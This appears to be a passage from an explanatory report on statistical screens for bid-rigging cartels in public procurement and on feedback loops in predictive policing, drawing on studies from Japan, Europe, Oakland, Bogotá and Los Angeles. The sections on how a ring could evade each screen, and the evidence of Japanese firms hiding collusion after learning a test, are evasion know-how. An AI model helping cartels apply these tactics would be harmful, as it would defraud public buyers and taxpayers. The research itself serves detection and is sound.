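The ease of generating documents matters most where the effort of producing them used to help deter misconduct. In Ecuador that effort was hardly a deterrent, because firms could add costs to their tax returns without attaching any evidence. Requiring invoices would once have made this more work, but a firm can now generate a year's worth of consistent invoices and matching correspondence. In procurement, officials can likewise obtain a plausible report on an emergency, and a friendly firm can produce a losing bid that reads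 nothing like the winner's. Such bids would weaken systems that look for similar text, such as the Chinese ones, and cartels have other ways to adapt.

Signs that a document was written with AI are poor evidence of fraud, because honest suppliers use AI too. A small firm with no legal department may rely on it to write an entire bid. A classifier that treated machine-written text as a sign of fraud would mostly flag honest firms that had used AI to save time.

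Records kept by a third party are harder to fake than a supplier's own. A supplier can invent an invoice, but would need an accomplice to make it appear in a bank's records or in another company's tax return. Site visits also remain useful, because a false document doesn't change how much gravel is on a road. But the third-party records in Ecuador covered only some of the firms' costs, and the authority could not tell which of the remaining costs were real without a full audit. Easily faked invoices also make full audits harder, because the auditor has to confirm each one with the firm that supposedly issued it.

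## Bid-rigging screens and cartels that adapt to them

The officials and firms in those studies mostly adapted individually. A bidding ring is a group of firms that agree in advance which of them will win a tender, so it controls several bids at once and can choose the pattern they leave in the records. Competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK look for rings with screens, which are statistical tests of bids for signs of collusion.

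### How a ring works

Suppose a town wants a road resurfaced and will pay at most 100 million yen, its reserve price. Five local firms agree that one of them, the designated winner, will bid 97 million. The others submit cover bids, meant to lose, of about 99 million. The town sees five bids and accepts the lowest, although real competition might have brought the price down to 85 million.

The ring also has to share the profits and stop its members from cheating. Members can take turns winning (rotation), or each can keep the customers it already has. A firm that sits out can get its share through a subcontract or a secret payment. A member that undercuts the designated winner can expect a price war. Transparency rules help the ring detect cheating, because they usually require buyers to publish the bids. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) describes a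 ring that, when it feared defection, kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers so that they would not know what price to beat.

Competition can leave the same traces as these arrangements. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) points out that a builder that has just won a lot of work may face higher costs on the next job and lose it to another firm, which looks like rotation. A dairy may supply the same school district every year because its depot is nearby. Chassang, Kawai and their colleagues therefore look at near-ties. If an incumbent dairy wins because its costs are lower, that advantage should already show in its bids, so when two bids are nearly equal, the incumbent should be about as likely to lose as to win.

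School milk auctions in Ohio in the 1980s fit this reasoning. Around Cincinnati, where dairies had agreed to protect incumbents, roughly 80% of narrow winners were incumbents, but only about 20% of narrow losers were. Outside that area, the figures were about 50% and 43%.

### Two screens from Japan

Another screen uses rebidding in Japanese construction tenders. The reserve price is secret, and if every bid is above it, the firms bid again. In a competitive tender, a firm that narrowly lost the first round should have a nearly even chance of beating the leader in the second.

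In data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first-round bids had almost tied. The firms in second and third place swapped positions about half the time. A cost advantage would not easily explain the near-tied cases, because a firm with such an advantage should have bid clearly lower in the first round. The obvious explanation is that the ring had chosen its winner and the other firms didn't care how their losing bids were ranked.

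Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, applied this idea to about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. They identified more than 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total, a figure that includes all their wins, whether or not the tender was rigged.

The other screen checks for isolated winning bids. In many Japanese auctions, losing bids just above the winning bid are strangely rare. The table shows two cases of a firm entering six auctions, with invented bids in millions of yen. The firm's bids are the same in both cases, but its rivals belong to its ring in one and compete with it in the other.

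| Auction | Firm's bid | Lowest rival bid in a ring | Lowest rival bid under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 |

The firm wins the first three auctions both in the ring and under competition. If each job costs it 90 million, it earns 15 million in total. Had it bid 2% more each time, it would still have won all three in the ring and earned 20.7 million, but under competition it would have won only the third and earned 7.9 million. A competitive firm facing the same rival bids as the firm in the ring would therefore give up 5.7 million by not bidding 2% more.

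Any winner can see afterwards that it could have charged a little more, so a few auctions prove nothing. The pattern has to persist over many auctions, when a firm that wanted to maximise its profit would have raised its bids. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, express the test in terms of D(ρ), the share of auctions that the firm would have won if it had raised every bid by a proportion ρ. The firm fails if

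[log D(ρ) − log D(0)] / log(1 + ρ) > −1 + μ

where μ is a small positive number. Roughly, raising bids by 2% should cost a competitive firm at least 2% of its wins. If it costs less, the firm would take in more money while building fewer roads, so its profit would rise whatever its costs are. The agency therefore doesn't need to know them.

### A model trained on 73 cartels

Unlike both of these screens, which start from what a competitive firm would do, a learned screen starts from what convicted cartels did. For *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues collected court and agency records on 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, and matched them to contracts from 2004 to 2021. They labelled 6,548 contracts as collusive because a convicted firm won them while its cartel was running. They used another 9,068 contracts, which the same firms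 won after the investigation began, as clean examples.

Their best model was a random forest. Its features include the number of bids, the price relative to the buyer's estimate, subcontracting, joint bids and the number of different buyers a firm sells to. Another feature is whether the first digits of contract prices follow Benford's law, a pattern in which 1 is the most common and 9 the rarest. The Chinese bid-checking systems compare the text of bids, but this model needs only standard procurement records. Those records often omit the prices of losing bids, so an agency relying on them could not run the Japanese screens on many of these contracts.

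The model's predicted risk was high when a firm's tenders attracted either very few bids or very many. That makes sense, because some rings hold bids back while others flood a tender with cover bids. A simple rule that lowered the risk score for every extra bid would miss the second kind.

The headline accuracy of 70% to 84% covers three quite different tests.

| Contracts in the test | Classified correctly | False-positive rate | Ranks a cartel contract above a clean one |
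|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from cartels also in the training data | 84% | 12% | 90% of the time |
| From cartels the model had not seen | 72% | 43% | 66% |
| From a country the model had not seen | 69% | 20% | 58% |

The 84% figure applies when an agency already knows about a cartel and wants to find more of its contracts. Finding unknown cartels is more useful, as Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge, but the model is much worse at it. Labelling every contract clean would be correct for 58% of the labelled data, and ranking pairs at random would be correct half the time. The false-positive rates depend on the chosen cut-off.

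Precision would also be lower wherever collusion is rarer than in the test data. In the easiest test, where about 40% of the contracts were collusive, precision was 80%. At the same error rates, it would be about 25% if 5% of the contracts were collusive.

The labels are also accurate only if firms stop colluding once an investigation begins. If some carry on more discreetly, the model learns to classify discreet collusion as competitive bidding.

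### How a ring could evade each screen

A ring that knew about the rebid screen could let the runner-up win some second rounds and compensate the original winner later. It could also avoid near-ties by keeping first-round bids further apart, although that would make its winning bids look more isolated.

The isolated-winner screen is easy to evade once the ring understands it. To pass the 2% version, a firm with 100 wins would need a rival's cover bid within 2% of its own in only about two of them. An agency could require more close bids, but it would then risk flagging honest firms.

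To evade the random forest, a ring could add or withhold cover bids until the number of bids looked ordinary. It could also replace subcontracts with informal payments, which procurement records don't show. As in the models of strategic classification, ring members would change the easiest features first, and they have the added advantage of being able to coordinate their changes. A firm's size and sector, which were among the model's most important predictors, would be hard to alter, but an honest firm can't change them to avoid being flagged either.

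A cartel would have to learn more to evade the random forest than to evade a published test, because the model combines more than 20 variables. But Fazekas and colleagues tested the model only on cartels that did not know about it, so its accuracy against cartels that do know about it is unknown.

### When a screen helps the cartel

A cartel that evades a screen leaves the agency no worse off than if it had no screen, apart from the cost of running it. Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004) raised a worse possibility, that a screen could strengthen a cartel. In their models, the authority investigates firms when prices change sharply, and a cartel can use the threat of an investigation to deter its members from breaking their agreement.

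In a simple example from Ortner and colleagues, two firms with no costs compete for one contract a year, with a reserve price of 100 million yen. Each firm values a yen next year at 0.4 yen today. If both bid 100 million and each wins half the time, a firm expects 50 million a year, and that income, including this year's, is worth about 83 million today. A firm that undercuts slightly gets nearly 100 million this year and nothing afterwards, because a price war follows. Undercutting is worth more than colluding, so the cartel can't survive.

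Suppose the regulator announces that in year ten it will review the bids and investigate both firms if the winning price ever changed abruptly. Such changes are a standard warning sign, since they may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. If one firm undercuts the other, the price war makes the price collapse and both firms face a penalty. Cheating gains a firm at most 50 million in the year it happens, so a penalty with a present value above that would deter it. The ring can now hold the price at or near 100 million until the test, because the regulator's penalty provides the punishment that the ring could not impose itself.

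### Safe tests

The price-jump test causes this trouble because a firm that leaves the ring is bound to fail it. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* proposes using only tests that any firm can pass by competing. Ortner and colleagues' latest version is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from July 2022, and the economics catalogue EconPapers listed no journal version in March 2026.

In their model, firms meet repeatedly in sealed-bid auctions that the lowest bidder wins. They may know a great deal about one another's costs or almost nothing. At a set date the regulator tests each firm on its last M auctions, and a firm that fails faces an investigation with an expected cost of K. A firm counts as competitive if each of its bids maximises its expected profit from that auction, given how the others bid. A test is safe if every competitive firm passes with probability

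P(pass) ≥ 1 − G(M), where G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows

This has to hold for all the costs and information that the regulator considers possible, even when every other firm in the auction is colluding.

A ring cannot use a safe test to deter its members from cheating, because a member that cheats can bid competitively throughout the monitoring period and will then pass almost surely. The regulator therefore adds an expected penalty of at most G(M) × K to the cheat's punishment, which becomes negligible with enough data, as long as the penalty doesn't grow faster than the error rate shrinks. An honest firm's expected loss from false accusations has the same limit. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the data accumulate, such tests don't let firms sustain any pattern of collusion that they couldn't have sustained without a regulator.

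One of their safe tests counts narrow losses. Suppose that preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the reserve price, which is a little below an estimate they cite for Californian highway contracts. A competitive firm won't bother to bid unless it expects to earn that back, so it must make at least 2% on any contract it wins. If it often lost by less than 0.5%, it could cut its bids by 0.5% and pick up those contracts too. More generally, if κ is the minimum cost of bidding and Δ is the width of a narrow loss, a competitive firm should lose narrowly with probability at most

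Δ/κ = 0.5/2 = 25%

The regulator sets its threshold above that 25%, say at 45% of auctions. The chance that a competitive firm fails is then at most exp(−0.2² × M/2), where M is the number of auctions and 0.2 is the gap between 45% and 25%. This upper bound is just under 14% for 100 auctions and under 0.04% for 400.

A safe test can also hurt a ring. In an example with two identical firms, collusion is most profitable when both bid the reserve price every time. Those ties fail the narrow-loss test, so the ring has to accept a lower price in some auctions. If the firms were barely patient enough to collude before the test, the loss of profit makes cheating attractive and the ring collapses. The result covers only rings near that threshold of patience.

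Many familiar screens are not safe. One common test flags firms whose bids respond to costs differently from other firms' bids, on the assumption that competitors respond in similar ways. If one ring member raises its bids as some measure of cost rises and another lowers them, a third firm can't resemble both, so it fails however it bids. The Swiss competition authority has used two other measures, the spread of bids within an auction and the gap between the winning and losing bids, to launch an investigation of construction firms. These measures are also unlikely to be safe, because they apply to an auction as a whole and an honest firm may bid in one that a ring has rigged.

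If an agency flags a firm only when the firm fails both a safe test and some other test, the combination is still safe. The agency could therefore still use an unsafe screen, or a learned model such as the random forest, to choose which firms to examine, and accuse only those that also fail a safe test.

### Do cartels actually adapt?

Ortner and colleagues offer some evidence of cartels adapting to screens, from about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier work had found signs of collusion. Very few bids came close to the winning bid, and very few winning bids came close to the reserve price. A ring would bid this way if it wanted to avoid screens for suspiciously similar bids. This adaptation would have created the isolated winning bids that another safe test detects.

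They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because there is no comparison with bids from before the firms had any reason to fear such a screen. They also mention another explanation, that a mediator was coordinating the ring's bids. A simpler possible motive is that designated losers bid well above the winner to make sure they lose.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) provide better evidence from an experiment in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*. They studied tenders of Japan's infrastructure ministry, which scores each bid by dividing its quality by its price. Among bids with nearly equal scores, winners and losers should have the same prices on average. This pattern fails when a ring chooses a low-quality firm to win, because better firms then have to charge much more to lose.

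The researchers tested more than 4,000 firms, inspected the charts of those that failed, and identified 240 that they were confident were not competing. They sorted these into groups that often bid in the same auctions, paired similar groups, and randomly chose one group from each pair. In February 2019, the 107 firms in the chosen groups received a letter that explained exactly how the test worked and compared the firm's chart with that of Nippo, a paving company that the competition authority had prosecuted for bid rigging.

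Before the letters, narrow losers in the treated groups charged about 2.0% more than the winners. Afterwards the gap was 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. In the other groups, the gap fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. This test alone would suggest that the letters had persuaded firms to compete.

However, winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price, which suggests that the collusion continued, since prices usually drop sharply when a cartel ends. Treated firms' auctions also had more bids above the reserve price, which cannot win. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality mark or none at all, so they no longer count as near-ties, and the ring could pass the test without giving up any profit. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms were hiding their collusion.

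The statistical support is modest. If the letters had no effect, random assignment would still have produced results this extreme on the two versions of the test about 6% of the time. The second version, which compares the scores of bids with nearly equal prices, showed no significant change by itself. The letters also came from economists with no power to punish anyone, so firms might react differently to a real investigation. Still, researchers have rarely told suspects how a detector worked and then observed their response, and the results here look much more like gaming than improvement.

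The firms' new habit of bidding above the reserve price was conspicuous too, because it is much like not bidding, a well-known warning sign. Adapting to one screen can therefore set off another. That helps an agency only if it runs the second screen, and a cartel that knows about both may find a way to avoid both.

### What safe tests let through

A ring can also pass both safe tests. In the examples above, a ring member could lose narrowly in 5% of its auctions, far below the 25% that competition allows, and a couple of close cover bids per 100 wins got it past the isolated-winner test. Because honest firms vary a lot, a test that flags none of them must also pass any ring that stays within the same range.

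Tests of this kind therefore tend to give minimum estimates. *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, 2022) found that at least about 3% of all auctions in Indonesia, and 5% of electronic ones, were not competitive. It could not reject the hypothesis of competition in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California, but that doesn't show that bidding there was clean. An agency that tests individual firms also needs many auctions for each firm, and a small builder may never enter 400.

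Ortner and colleagues show that, in their model, a cartel that survives under a safe test will have adapted to pass it almost every time. A year without flags therefore doesn't show that the cartels have gone, and an agency that counts flags would have to check something else, such as prices, to find out.

A correct flag is rarely enough to win a case. Ortner and colleagues argue that failing a safe test is strong evidence of collusion because competition can't explain it. They think it could meet the standard the US Supreme Court set in 2007, when it ruled that conduct consistent with collusion is not enough to start an antitrust lawsuit. Chassang and Kawai are more cautious, noting that suspicious bids alone often give no grounds for legal action, and that the law punishes agreements to fix prices, whereas firms can avoid competing without making one. Most usable evidence on American cartels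 comes from members who confess in return for leniency. A flag can help an investigator get a warrant or frighten a member into confessing.

A buyer who suspects a ring can also change the auction rules without proving that the ring exists. When some Japanese towns introduced minimum prices, bids fell in auctions that were probably rigged. A minimum price limits how low a price war can go, which weakens the ring's threat against members who cheat and outsiders who enter. Scoring bids on quality also lowered prices at the infrastructure ministry, apparently because ring members could no longer be sure that the intended firm would win. But the 240 flagged firms bid in auctions that used those scores, which suggests that scoring did not get rid of rings.

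## Predictive policing and data shaped by past patrols

Members of a bidding ring distort data on purpose, but an agency can also distort its own data unintentionally by looking for misconduct mostly where it has found some before. Most research on this feedback loop concerns predictive policing, in which police use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them.

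### Places, people and two kinds of record

Place-based systems forecast locations. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, marked small squares on a city map for officers to patrol. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the predicted rate of crime in square n at time t as

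λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's baseline crime rate, and the sum covers every earlier recorded crime there, with tᵢ the time of each. Each crime triggers θ more on average, and ω is the rate at which this effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.03 expected crimes a day at first and half as many a week later. The formula doesn't include race or income, but it includes only crimes in police records.

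Person-based systems score individuals. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him not to commit further crimes. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List, which used arrest and location data to forecast who might be involved in violence.

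Some crimes, such as burglary, enter police records when victims report them, wherever the patrols are. Officers discover others, such as drug dealing, which rarely has a victim who calls the police. Extra patrols in a district will therefore produce more records of drug dealing even if dealing is no more common there than elsewhere. They should have much less effect on the number of reported burglaries.

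### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows with a simple model how discovered crimes can mislead a police force. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each incident on record, marked with its district. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district marked on it. If the officer finds an incident there, another ball for that district goes into the urn, while incidents in the other district add no balls.

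Let x be the share of balls marked A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a day's patrol finds an incident in each district. The chance that the next new ball is marked A is then

xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B]

Suppose the true rates are 11% in A and 10% in B. If patrols should match each district's share of crime, A should get 52.4% of them. Starting from an even split, A supplies that share of the new records. But once A's share of all records reaches 52.4%, it supplies 54.8% of the next ones, and at 90% it supplies 90.8%. Whatever A's share is, the new records push it higher. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to A.

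If the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to x, A's current share. The next record comes from A with that probability, so nothing corrects an early imbalance. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every long-run split is equally likely. But if it starts with 750 balls for A and 250 for B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, the split will stay close to 75–25 even though the districts are identical.

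The result for unequal rates describes the very long run, and a small difference in rates takes an enormous time to matter. If A and B start with equal records, have rates of 11% and 10%, and accumulate records at those average rates, A's records must grow about 31-billion-fold before A gets 90% of patrols. In practice, the imbalance in the starting records would matter far more. The process is faster when the gap in crime is larger and when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland districts that had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed per day. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all of them.

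Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. In the 11% and 10% example, if the model weights reported and discovered incidents equally and both match the true rates, the paper's formula gives A a long-run share of 53.6%, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, it gives about 60% instead of 57%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when a forecast is most useful.

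### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the discovered incidents. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident on each day of patrol in either district, and spends 900 of 1,000 days in A. The officer will find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction drops each incident with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol was sent to that district. It keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves about nine for each. If A's true rate were 11%, it would leave about 9.9 for A and 9 for B, which matches the ratio of the true rates. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

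Because the correction changes only the inputs, a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol's forecasts 300 times. With the original data, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle on the correct ratio, whereas the corrected data made them fluctuate around it, with considerable noise.

The correction can't help if one district gets no patrols, since there is nothing to reweight. It also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search people more aggressively in A, the records from A will remain inflated after the correction.

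### Simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

Lum and Isaac began by comparing two maps of Oakland, California. One showed drug arrests in 2010, and the other showed the likely number of drug users, which they estimated by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

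They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records of drug crimes for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all groups. The bias was already in the records, so this result did not depend on a feedback loop. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crimes in every square they targeted, and fed these extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the rest then kept widening. Because the 20% is a guess, the simulation shows that the loop can happen but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

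PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests to make its predictions. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, therefore examined a system that uses only crimes reported by victims. They took their figures from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

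Differences in reporting rates distort the comparison between two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims and 13% of those victims reported the crime, so about 2.3% of residents appear in the police data. In Kennedy, 13% were victims but 28% of them reported it, which gives about 3.6%. The police data therefore make Kennedy's crime rate look over 50% higher than Usaquén's, although it was lower.

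Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day the model picked 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots. Usaquén got a fifth of the hot spots that its actual crime justified, while Kennedy got about 26% too many. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be picked.

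Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong squares. A single rate for a whole district can't show which streets had the unreported crimes. To correct that, a city would need representative surveys of hundreds of tiny areas. There is also no simple rule about which communities report least. In American studies that Akpinar and colleagues cite, Black people assaulted by Black offenders were more likely to report the crime than victims in other racial pairings.

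The Bogotá simulation leaves out the effect of patrols on later records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) includes it, using real crime records from Baltimore. The study compares PredPol with two simpler maps of where crime had been densest, over 300 simulated days from January 2019. One map uses the past month of records, and the other uses a year or more. These maps represent ordinary hot-spot policing, which predates predictive software.

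In the simulation, one officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a crime, two have a 75% chance, and so on. The detected crimes then influence where officers go the next day. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes in the data (all types or only aggravated assaults), and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none. The table shows the number of scenarios in which each kind of bias grew.

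| System | Inequality between neighbourhoods | Racial gap in police per crime | Racial gap in share of police |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| One-month map | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Longer-history map | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Two measures of bias, inequality between neighbourhoods and the racial gap in police per crime, grew in about two-thirds of the runs. Another measure, the racial gap in the share of police, grew in only a third. PredPol was the most accurate system in seven scenarios and on average the fairest in most, but its bias tended to grow fastest. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change over a longer period.

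The direction of the bias also varied. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data only on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used data on all types of crime. This helps to explain why the racial gap sometimes narrowed. If a system starts with more police in Black neighbourhoods and drifts towards white ones, the gap shrinks before it reverses, so a narrowing gap may be only a stage in the feedback loop.

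These results also depend on treating Baltimore's police records as a complete and accurate account of crime. If the records already undercount crime in some neighbourhoods, the simulation's measure of bias relies on a biased baseline. The simulation gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which the Bogotá survey suggests is unrealistic, and assumes that police presence never prevents a crime.

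### Trials with real patrols

The best field evidence on bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or the division's crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report.

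Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them, and found no significant difference in ethnic make-up. In the Foothill division, for example, Latinos made up about 69% of arrests on both kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions, adjusted for the number of days. The algorithm's boxes had more than twice as much reported crime as the analysts' boxes, so arrests per crime did not go up.

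The trial shows that the algorithm probably didn't make arrests much more biased than the analysts did, but not that either was unbiased. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, notes that PredPol's founders did the study and argued only that the software was no worse. In the Southwest division, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at six. The statistical test found no significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests across the three divisions, but with so few arrests inside the boxes, it could have missed a moderate one.

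The effect on crime is less certain. At average levels of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the difference between the two was not, so the trial doesn't establish that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictions had reduced crime, according to Akpinar and colleagues. The Shreveport model used recent juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole as predictors, so past enforcement affected its forecasts more directly than in Los Angeles.

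The research organisation RAND evaluated the Shreveport trial and Chicago's Strategic Subject List; neither evaluation tested PredPol. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, cite both evaluations as finding no evidence that the tools prevented crime.

A trial in Pittsburgh had better results. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols that lead to so few arrests add almost nothing to police records, so they can hardly start the feedback loop in the urn model. Akpinar and colleagues still warn that loops are possible if police choose hot spots using victimless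 crimes such as drug offences.

Two journalists at The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software, since renamed Geolitica, made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported, according to a summary on LLRX, a site about law and technology.

### Why the findings can all be true

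The Oakland simulation used drug crimes, whose number on record depends on where officers look, while the Los Angeles trial used thefts and burglaries, which are recorded mainly when victims report them. Brantingham and colleagues, the developers, write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that police enforce at their discretion, and their critics largely agree.

The studies also used different benchmarks. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's choices with estimated drug use, while the Los Angeles trial compared them with human analysts' choices. If the analysts relied on the same lopsided records, the software could match their choices and still be far from the actual pattern of crime. The Baltimore simulation partly supports this idea, since the simpler hot-spot maps also had feedback loops.

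The trial was also too short to show what years of retraining would do, since it lasted between five and eight months in each Los Angeles division. Neither the trial nor the Bogotá simulation was designed to measure a feedback loop that grows over time.

A forecast can be nearly always wrong and still be much better than chance, because any particular crime is rare in any particular place on a given day. Suppose a place picked at random would have had a matching crime 0.1% of the time. Software that was right 0.4% of the time would be four times as good, but an officer who followed it would still be in the wrong place 249 times out of 250. The Plainfield count has no such baseline, so it is better evidence that the predictions were of little practical use than that they contained no information. The Los Angeles figures are relative, so they show that there was twice as much crime in the algorithm's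 boxes, but not how often a patrol would come across any.

### When a correct prediction looks wrong

In the urn model, acting on a prediction makes it look more accurate than it is, but it can also have the opposite effect. Suppose police rate 100 cases of domestic abuse as high risk, and 60 of them would lead to more serious violence without intervention. The police offer protection in all 100 cases and prevent the violence in 40 of the 60. The records will then show more serious violence in 20 cases and 80 apparent false alarms. Precision will seem to be 20%, although 60% of the original predictions were correct.

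Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier call this a censoring problem in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2026), because the intervention hides what would otherwise have happened. It is related to the selective labels problem, except that the outcome is known for every case but misleading for some.

Police in England and Wales use a 28-item questionnaire and their own judgement to classify domestic abuse cases as standard, medium or high risk. High-risk cases get protective services. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) describes data on about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019. In 89% of the cases that led to another call about serious violence or a sexual offence within a year, officers had not given a high-risk rating. When one such case is paired with a case without a repeat, the officers'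 ratings rank the two correctly only slightly more often than chance.

Such poor figures could in principle mean that the protective services worked very well. To check, the researchers used a causal forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate how much an intervention changes the outcome for cases with particular features. They used it to estimate what would probably have happened without the intervention, and judged the officers' predictions against those outcomes. As expected, the adjustment produced more correct warnings and fewer false alarms, but the officers still performed poorly, and in some cases worse than chance.

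Related work makes it unlikely that successful protection explains the officers' results. Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, found that pressing charges substantially reduced violent repeat abuse, while the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect. Charges may therefore have made some correct predictions look wrong by preventing the predicted violence, but the services that followed a high-risk rating probably did so in few cases. Both the estimates and the correction assume that interventions are effectively random among cases with the same recorded details. Grogger calls this a strong assumption. It would fail if officers pressed charges because a suspect seemed dangerous for reasons they didn't record.

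These predictions came from police officers, but a classifier would have the same problem if an agency retrained it on the outcomes. It would learn to rate cases like the successfully protected ones as fairly safe, and the agency might then withdraw the protection. The same can happen in hot-spot policing if patrols deter burglars, the model then sends the patrols elsewhere, and the burglars return. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes balancing loops like these, which resist change, from reinforcing loops like the urn.

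Records from patrolled areas alone aren't enough to judge a forecast's accuracy, because patrols uncover some crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded and deter others. The Plainfield journalists avoided both effects by counting only predictions for places the police had not patrolled. But the police may already have considered crime less likely in those places.

### Police use in 2026

Police forces are still adopting forecasting and many other AI tools. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from an American think tank, describes careful place-based prediction as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which strong evidence supports. It describes results in other applications as more mixed. Jorgensen and colleagues are more sceptical about forecasts for particular times and places, because so few crimes occur in any small area. They think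 police can identify lasting hot spots of violence by combining their own records with hospital and ambulance data. An assault victim who never calls the police may still need an ambulance, so these data would also fill some of the gaps that distort forecasts in a city like Bogotá.

Jorgensen and colleagues also asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in the UK, working in groups, to judge 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four that rated the profiling of individuals said police should not use it. The participants came largely from networks concerned with racial bias, so their views may not be typical of British police or the public.

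There is still little evidence about the systems now in use. British guidance advises police forces to evaluate how their tools affect different groups, but Jorgensen and colleagues report that forces rarely do so or publish the results. By 2025, only two entries about police tools had appeared in the UK's public register of algorithmic tools, which is voluntary for police forces. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses in policing and puts conditions on others.

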